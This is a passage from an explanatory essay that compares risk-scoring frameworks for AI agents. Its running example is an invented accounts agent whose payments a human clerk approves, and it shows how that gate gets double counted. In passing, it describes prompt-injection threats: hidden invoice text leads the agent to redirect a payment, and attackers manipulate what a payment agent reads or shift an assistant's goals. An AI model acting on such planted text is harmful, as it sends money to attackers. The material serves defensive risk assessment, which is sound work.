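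AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools and memory. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A final score from 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and anything higher is Critical.

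Suppose hidden text in an invoice can make the accounts agent replace a supplier's account number with an attacker's. The flaw has an invented base score of 6.0, and a researcher has shown the attack works. Without the clerk, the agent scores 1 each for autonomy, tools, use of natural language and long-term memory, and 0.5 for each of the other six features, for a total of 7.0. The uplift is (10 − 6.0) × 0.70 × 0.97 = 2.716, and the final score is 8.7, or High.

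### Three places to count the clerk

The autonomy factor depends on whether the agent can act without a human co-signing, and it scores 0 if a human is always in the loop. Counting the clerk under this factor reduces the factor sum from 7.0 to 6.0. But the clerk is also a mitigation, so an assessor could count the clerk under the mitigation factor instead, or under both.

| How the assessor counts the clerk | Calculation | Score | Band |
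|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | (6.0 + 2.716) × 1.00 | 8.7 | High |
| As zero autonomy | (6.0 + 2.328) × 1.00 | 8.3 | High |
| As partial mitigation | (6.0 + 2.716) × 0.83 | 7.2 | High |
| As zero autonomy and partial mitigation | (6.0 + 2.328) × 0.83 | 6.9 | Medium |
| As strong mitigation | (6.0 + 2.716) × 0.67 | 5.8 | Medium |
| As zero autonomy and strong mitigation | (6.0 + 2.328) × 0.67 | 5.6 | Medium |

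If the clerk is a partial mitigation, double counting moves the flaw from High to Medium, although the agent and the clerk haven't changed. The extra 0.3 matters because OWASP tells assessors to ignore differences within a band but act on those that cross a boundary. OWASP also suggests that a committee use the scores to help classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk, and that this class determine whether the agent needs more human-in-the-loop safeguards. Counting the clerk twice could therefore help persuade the committee that the agent doesn't need a clerk, which is the circularity problem again.

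An assessor might also count the clerk in a third place, the base score, through CVSS's "user interaction" metric. This metric records whether an attack needs someone other than the attacker to take part, and the invoice attack succeeds only if the clerk approves the payment. If that lowered the base score from 6.0 to a hypothetical 5.0, counting the clerk in all three places would give (5.0 + 2.91) × 0.83 = 6.6. OWASP's worked examples don't clarify how to use the metric. In one, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals, and OWASP records active user interaction because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", although the CVSS metric is about people other than the attacker.

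The clerk also lowers the score much less through the autonomy factor than through the mitigation factor. For the invoice flaw, zero autonomy takes off 0.4, while partial mitigation takes off 1.5. The reduction for zero autonomy shrinks as flaws get worse, because each of the ten features can add at most a tenth of the gap between the base score and 10. One of OWASP's examples, in which an attacker misuses a fully autonomous agent's tools, has a base score of 9.4 and a final score of 9.9. If a person had to approve every action, the final score would still round to 9.9. The mitigation factor reduces the whole score. Even a 10 becomes 6.7 with strong mitigations, so no flaw with strong mitigations can be rated High or Critical.

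The two factors also require different evidence. An autonomy score of 0 requires only that a human is always in the loop, even a clerk who approves everything without reading it or who misses as much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The mitigation factor stays at 1.00 unless the assessor can show that the safeguards work. A safeguard that nobody has tested against realistic misuse counts as partial at most, and a strong one must have passed such tests and be consistently enforceable.

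An assessor who wants one AIVSS score could therefore leave autonomy at 1.0 and count the clerk only as a mitigation. This departs from the wording of the autonomy factor, but it makes credit for the clerk depend on evidence. The assessor could instead follow the wording, score autonomy at zero because of the clerk, and reserve the mitigation factor for other safeguards, such as the payment limit. Either choice avoids counting the clerk twice if every assessor in the company makes the same one.

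The company can't work out its losses from the score under either choice. A clerk who catches 75% of bad payments reduces the expected loss by three-quarters, but the mitigation factor can't reduce the score by more than a third. OWASP set that limit by judgement, reasoning that no safeguard can fully remove the risk from an agent, and calls it provisional until companies report real data. It also warns that averaging scores is meaningless because equal gaps between them don't represent equal differences in harm.

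### Formulas that multiply the effect of human review

Human review can have a much larger effect when a formula multiplies two terms that both depend on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj, whose method for banks counts an agent's tools however rarely it uses them, calculate risk as

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tool score goes up to 20. A total of 28.5 or more puts the agent in Tier 1, the highest, and a total below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3.

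Human review can lower both the impact score and the autonomy score. On the impact scale, an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation" scores 10, and one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker scores 5. On the autonomy scale, an agent whose individual actions nobody reviews scores 5, and one that needs approval for every action scores 1.

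Suppose the accounts agent has four tools, which read invoices (0.5), draft payments (2.5), send payments (5.0) and lift the limit (5.0). Its tool score is 13.0, which adds 5.2 to the total. Suppose also that its impact is 10 without the clerk.

| Where the assessor counts the clerk | Impact | Autonomy | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 5 | 35.2 | 1 |
| Impact only | 5 | 5 | 20.2 | 2 |
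| Autonomy only | 10 | 1 | 11.2 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 8.2 | 3 |

Double counting doesn't change the tier here, because the autonomy scale alone moves the agent from the top tier to the bottom one. Any agent that needs approval for every action would end up there. Even with the maximum impact and tool scores, it reaches only 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.0, which is below 15.2. A trading agent that could ruin the bank would therefore be in Tier 3 if someone clicked "approve" on each trade.

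The tier determines how the bank tests the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj require a Tier 1 agent to withstand hostile prompts before it goes live, but check only the outputs of a Tier 3 agent. An agent with a human approver would therefore skip the tests that show how easily an attacker could get it to propose something harmful. Those results are useful when the only protection is a person who may not notice a harmful proposal.

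Double counting can change the tier when human control is weaker. An autonomy score of 2 means that actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. With that score, the accounts agent would get 17.2 (Tier 2) with an impact of 10, but 11.2 (Tier 3) if the assessor also cut the impact to 5.

Narayanan and Nagaraj define impact as the maximum potential harm. The clerk doesn't lower that maximum, because a bad payment costs just as much if the clerk misses it. Taking human confirmation out of the impact scale would remove the double counting, but the bank would still need another rule, such as a minimum tier for agents with irreversible tools, to stop approval alone from putting a dangerous agent in the bottom tier.

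The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact.

Each score runs from 1 to 3 in the scoring table, although the text mentions a five-point scale. Enforced approvals for sensitive actions lower the autonomy score. Impact is the worst plausible harm "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", so an assessor could easily count the approvals again when scoring impact. If the accounts agent scored 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 without the clerk, lowering autonomy to 2 would cut the total by a third, to 36, and lowering impact to 2 as well would cut it by another third, to 24.

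The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to keep the four scores as well as the total, because two systems with the same total can have very different risks. The accounts agent, at 2 × 2 × 3 × 3, has the same total as a customer service agent at 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, which has less access but needs nobody's approval. A careless clerk would make the accounts agent much riskier but wouldn't affect the customer service agent. Keeping the separate scores also makes mistakes easier to find. The Alliance's example of a high-risk agent has scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and a printed total of 48, but those scores multiply to 54.

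### When the highest score decides the tier

In the TrustX framework, a gate is much less able to hide a dangerous function, because a single score of 3 makes an agent high-risk. An agent whose highest score is 2 is medium-risk, and only an agent with twelve 1s is low-risk. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say helps to separate low from medium risk. But it never affects the tier, because twelve 1s average 1, which is below the cut-off of 1.5, and any 2 rules out low risk whatever the average.

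TrustX also considers human approval in two places. It scores oversight as one of the twelve aspects, and it separately rates an agent as high-risk if it is at L5, the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels. This does little harm because TrustX uses the highest result to set the tier and doesn't multiply the results. The accounts agent scores 1 for oversight with the clerk and would score 3 without the clerk, but it is high-risk either way because it executes transactions. Approval can lower the tier only when the agent was high-risk solely because it lacked approval. For example, an agent that edits internal project plans might go from high-risk to medium-risk once someone had to approve each edit.

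The drawback is that the accounts agent would stay in the high-risk tier if the company removed the clerk, even though its expected loss would quadruple. Only the oversight score would change, so to notice the increase, the company would need to keep the twelve scores and have someone look at them.

Readers can also use those scores to spot mistakes. Liu and colleagues' example of a transaction agent gets the 1 for authority to act mentioned earlier, which the rubric reserves for "read-only or advisory" agents. It also gets a 1 for reversibility, which means that its actions are fully reversible. Neither mistake is visible in its total of 15 out of a possible 36.

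### Checking that a gate exists

LatticeFlow AI's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions* scores the gates separately. The operator lists the actions it considers high-risk and supplies a description of the system. An AI model then checks whether the description includes a human approval step for each listed action. An action scores 1 if the description includes that step and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the average.

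The accounts agent would score 1.0, because both payments and limit changes need approval. If only payments did, the average would be 0.5. LatticeFlow AI's example assistant has one gated action and one ungated action but shows a score of 0.0, which may be for the ungated action alone.

The check tests whether a gate is defined, not whether it works, so the score would still be 1.0 if a clerk approved 400 payments in a minute. The score also depends on which actions the operator lists, so listing fewer could improve it. If the company left limit changes off the list and required no approval for them, its score would stay at 1.0, although the AI model might mention the omission in its comments.

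Under Srivastava's four levels of assurance, a perfect score is evidence only for the lowest level, that a safeguard exists. The check is still useful because a company can easily repeat it after every software update and notice when an approval step has disappeared. This works only if the description matches the running software. Hsu and colleagues treat a claim about an agent's controls as false if a control appears in the documents but not in the running configuration.

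### What a single number does well

A number gives a company with 200 agents a quick way to decide which ones to examine first. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used an earlier version of AIVSS to rank threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google system that lets agents pay for things on a user's behalf. Of the 48 threats they found, eight reached the High band in at least one of the five ways of setting up the system. They then built five demonstrations that covered all eight threats and developed ways to prevent those threats.

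The ranking gave no discount for mitigations, so it measured inherent risk. That was sensible because the protocol's approval step helps with some threats more than others. When users are present, they approve each purchase, and a digital signature protects it from later changes. But an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads beforehand, so that the user approves a purchase that isn't what they wanted. Applying one discount for user approval to all 48 threats would have hidden that difference.

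A ranking can be fairly reliable even when its labels are not. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a format for recording the authority a company has given its agents, compares two formulas for scoring them. The formulas' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship, but they gave an agent the same label, out of five, only 46% of the time. *AgentRiskBOM* therefore recommends using the score to decide what to review and to notice changes, but not to certify an agent as safe. Company policies usually attach requirements to labels such as "High", so they depend on the labels, which are less reliable than the ranking.

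A company also can't tell from a single number what to fix. With the clerk as a partial mitigation, the invoice flaw scores 7.2. The same agent without a clerk would also score 7.2 for a trivial flaw with a base of 1.3, because nearly all of it would come from the uplift. In the first case, the company should repair the flaw and find out how well the clerk checks payments. In the second, OWASP would advise restricting the agent or increasing human oversight, since repairing the flaw would barely change the score.

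Two numbers keep most of the simplicity. Using the earlier monthly figures, the company could list its accounts agent and its refund agent like this:

| Agent | Inherent risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent, with the clerk | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Refund agent, with no gate | $8,000 | $8,000 |

One combined score could help the company decide where to add a safeguard or which existing safeguard to check first, but not both. The company should add a safeguard to the refund agent, which has the highest residual risk, and start its checks with the accounts agent's safeguard, because that agent has the highest inherent risk.

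### A two-part record for the accounts agent

Hsu and colleagues go further and replace the score with a structured record they call a profile. The profile records how autonomously an agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. It also includes the evidence for those claims, a period of validity and the changes that would void it. The company cannot issue a profile if a safety requirement fails, however well the agent does on average.

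Their profile keeps permitted actions and controls in separate fields, so adding an approval step doesn't remove an action from the list. It doesn't require an estimate of the loss with and without each control, which the company would need in order to see how much depends on the clerk. A record for the accounts agent could combine the two ideas. The first part would describe what the agent can do and how much harm would follow if nobody checked it:

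| | Supplier payments | Limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Sends money through the company's bank | Raises the limit on a single payment |
| State | Connected and gated | Connected and gated |
| Use | About 400 a month, routine | About two a year, exceptional |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often not, once the money has gone | The limit, yes; payments made under it, often not |
| Inherent risk | $240,000 a year | $40,000 a year, from rare losses of $2 million |

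The second part would describe the gates and how much credit they have earned:

| | Supplier payments | Limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The clerk confirms each payment | The manager approves each change |
| What enforces it | The bank refuses payments without the clerk's credentials | The bank refuses changes without the manager's credentials |
| Evidence | The clerk caught 30 of 40 planted invoices | None yet |
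| Catch rate credited | 75% | 0% |
| Residual risk | $60,000 a year | $40,000 a year |
| What the gate may miss | A changed digit in an account number | A forged invoice that also fools the manager |
| Rate again if | The clerk's step changes, the clerk can approve a supplier permanently, or a new model replaces the old one | The agent uses the function a third time in a year, or someone raises the maximum limit |

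The dollar figures are the invented ones from earlier, which include four bad payments a month at $5,000 each. A fraudulent payment made just after a limit change belongs only in the second column, so that the company doesn't count the same loss twice.

The manager gets no credit because nobody has tested whether the manager would refuse a bad request. The 90% catch rate in the earlier example, which would reduce the residual risk to $4,000, was a guess. Entering 0% follows the auditors' rule that an untested control leaves the risk unchanged. This probably underrates the manager, but it shows the company what a test could be worth.

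The clerk's 75% is uncertain too. The clerk caught 30 out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 60%, which would put the residual risk at $96,000 a year instead of $60,000. A careful assessor would enter both figures. The company should also record how it ran the test, including how many invoices it planted at once.

If the company removed the clerk, the first part of the record would stay the same, but the credit in the second part would fall to 0% and the residual risk would return to $240,000. If an automated check replaced the clerk, the assessor would need new evidence for the gate but wouldn't have to reconsider what the agent can do. If a better model halved the number of bad payments, the inherent risk would fall to $120,000, and the assessor would have to test the clerk again, because people tend to miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rarer. A single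 score would go up or down in each case without showing which change had caused it.

The record takes more work than a score, and each extra entry can go out of date. But a company doesn't need the same detail for every agent. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance. At the first, the company compiles the profile from its own documents; at the second, it tests the agent in the environment where it runs; and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. The meeting-booking agent could stay at the first level, with a record of a few lines and no credit for its approval step, because its inherent risk is small.

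The events that trigger a new rating are the most important thing to spell out. OWASP, Liu and colleagues and the Cloud Security Alliance all recommend reassessing an agent after significant changes. Removing an approval step arguably counts as one, but a manager who is trying to save the clerk's time may not think so. Hsu and colleagues are more explicit, since weakened controls can void or narrow a profile under their scheme.
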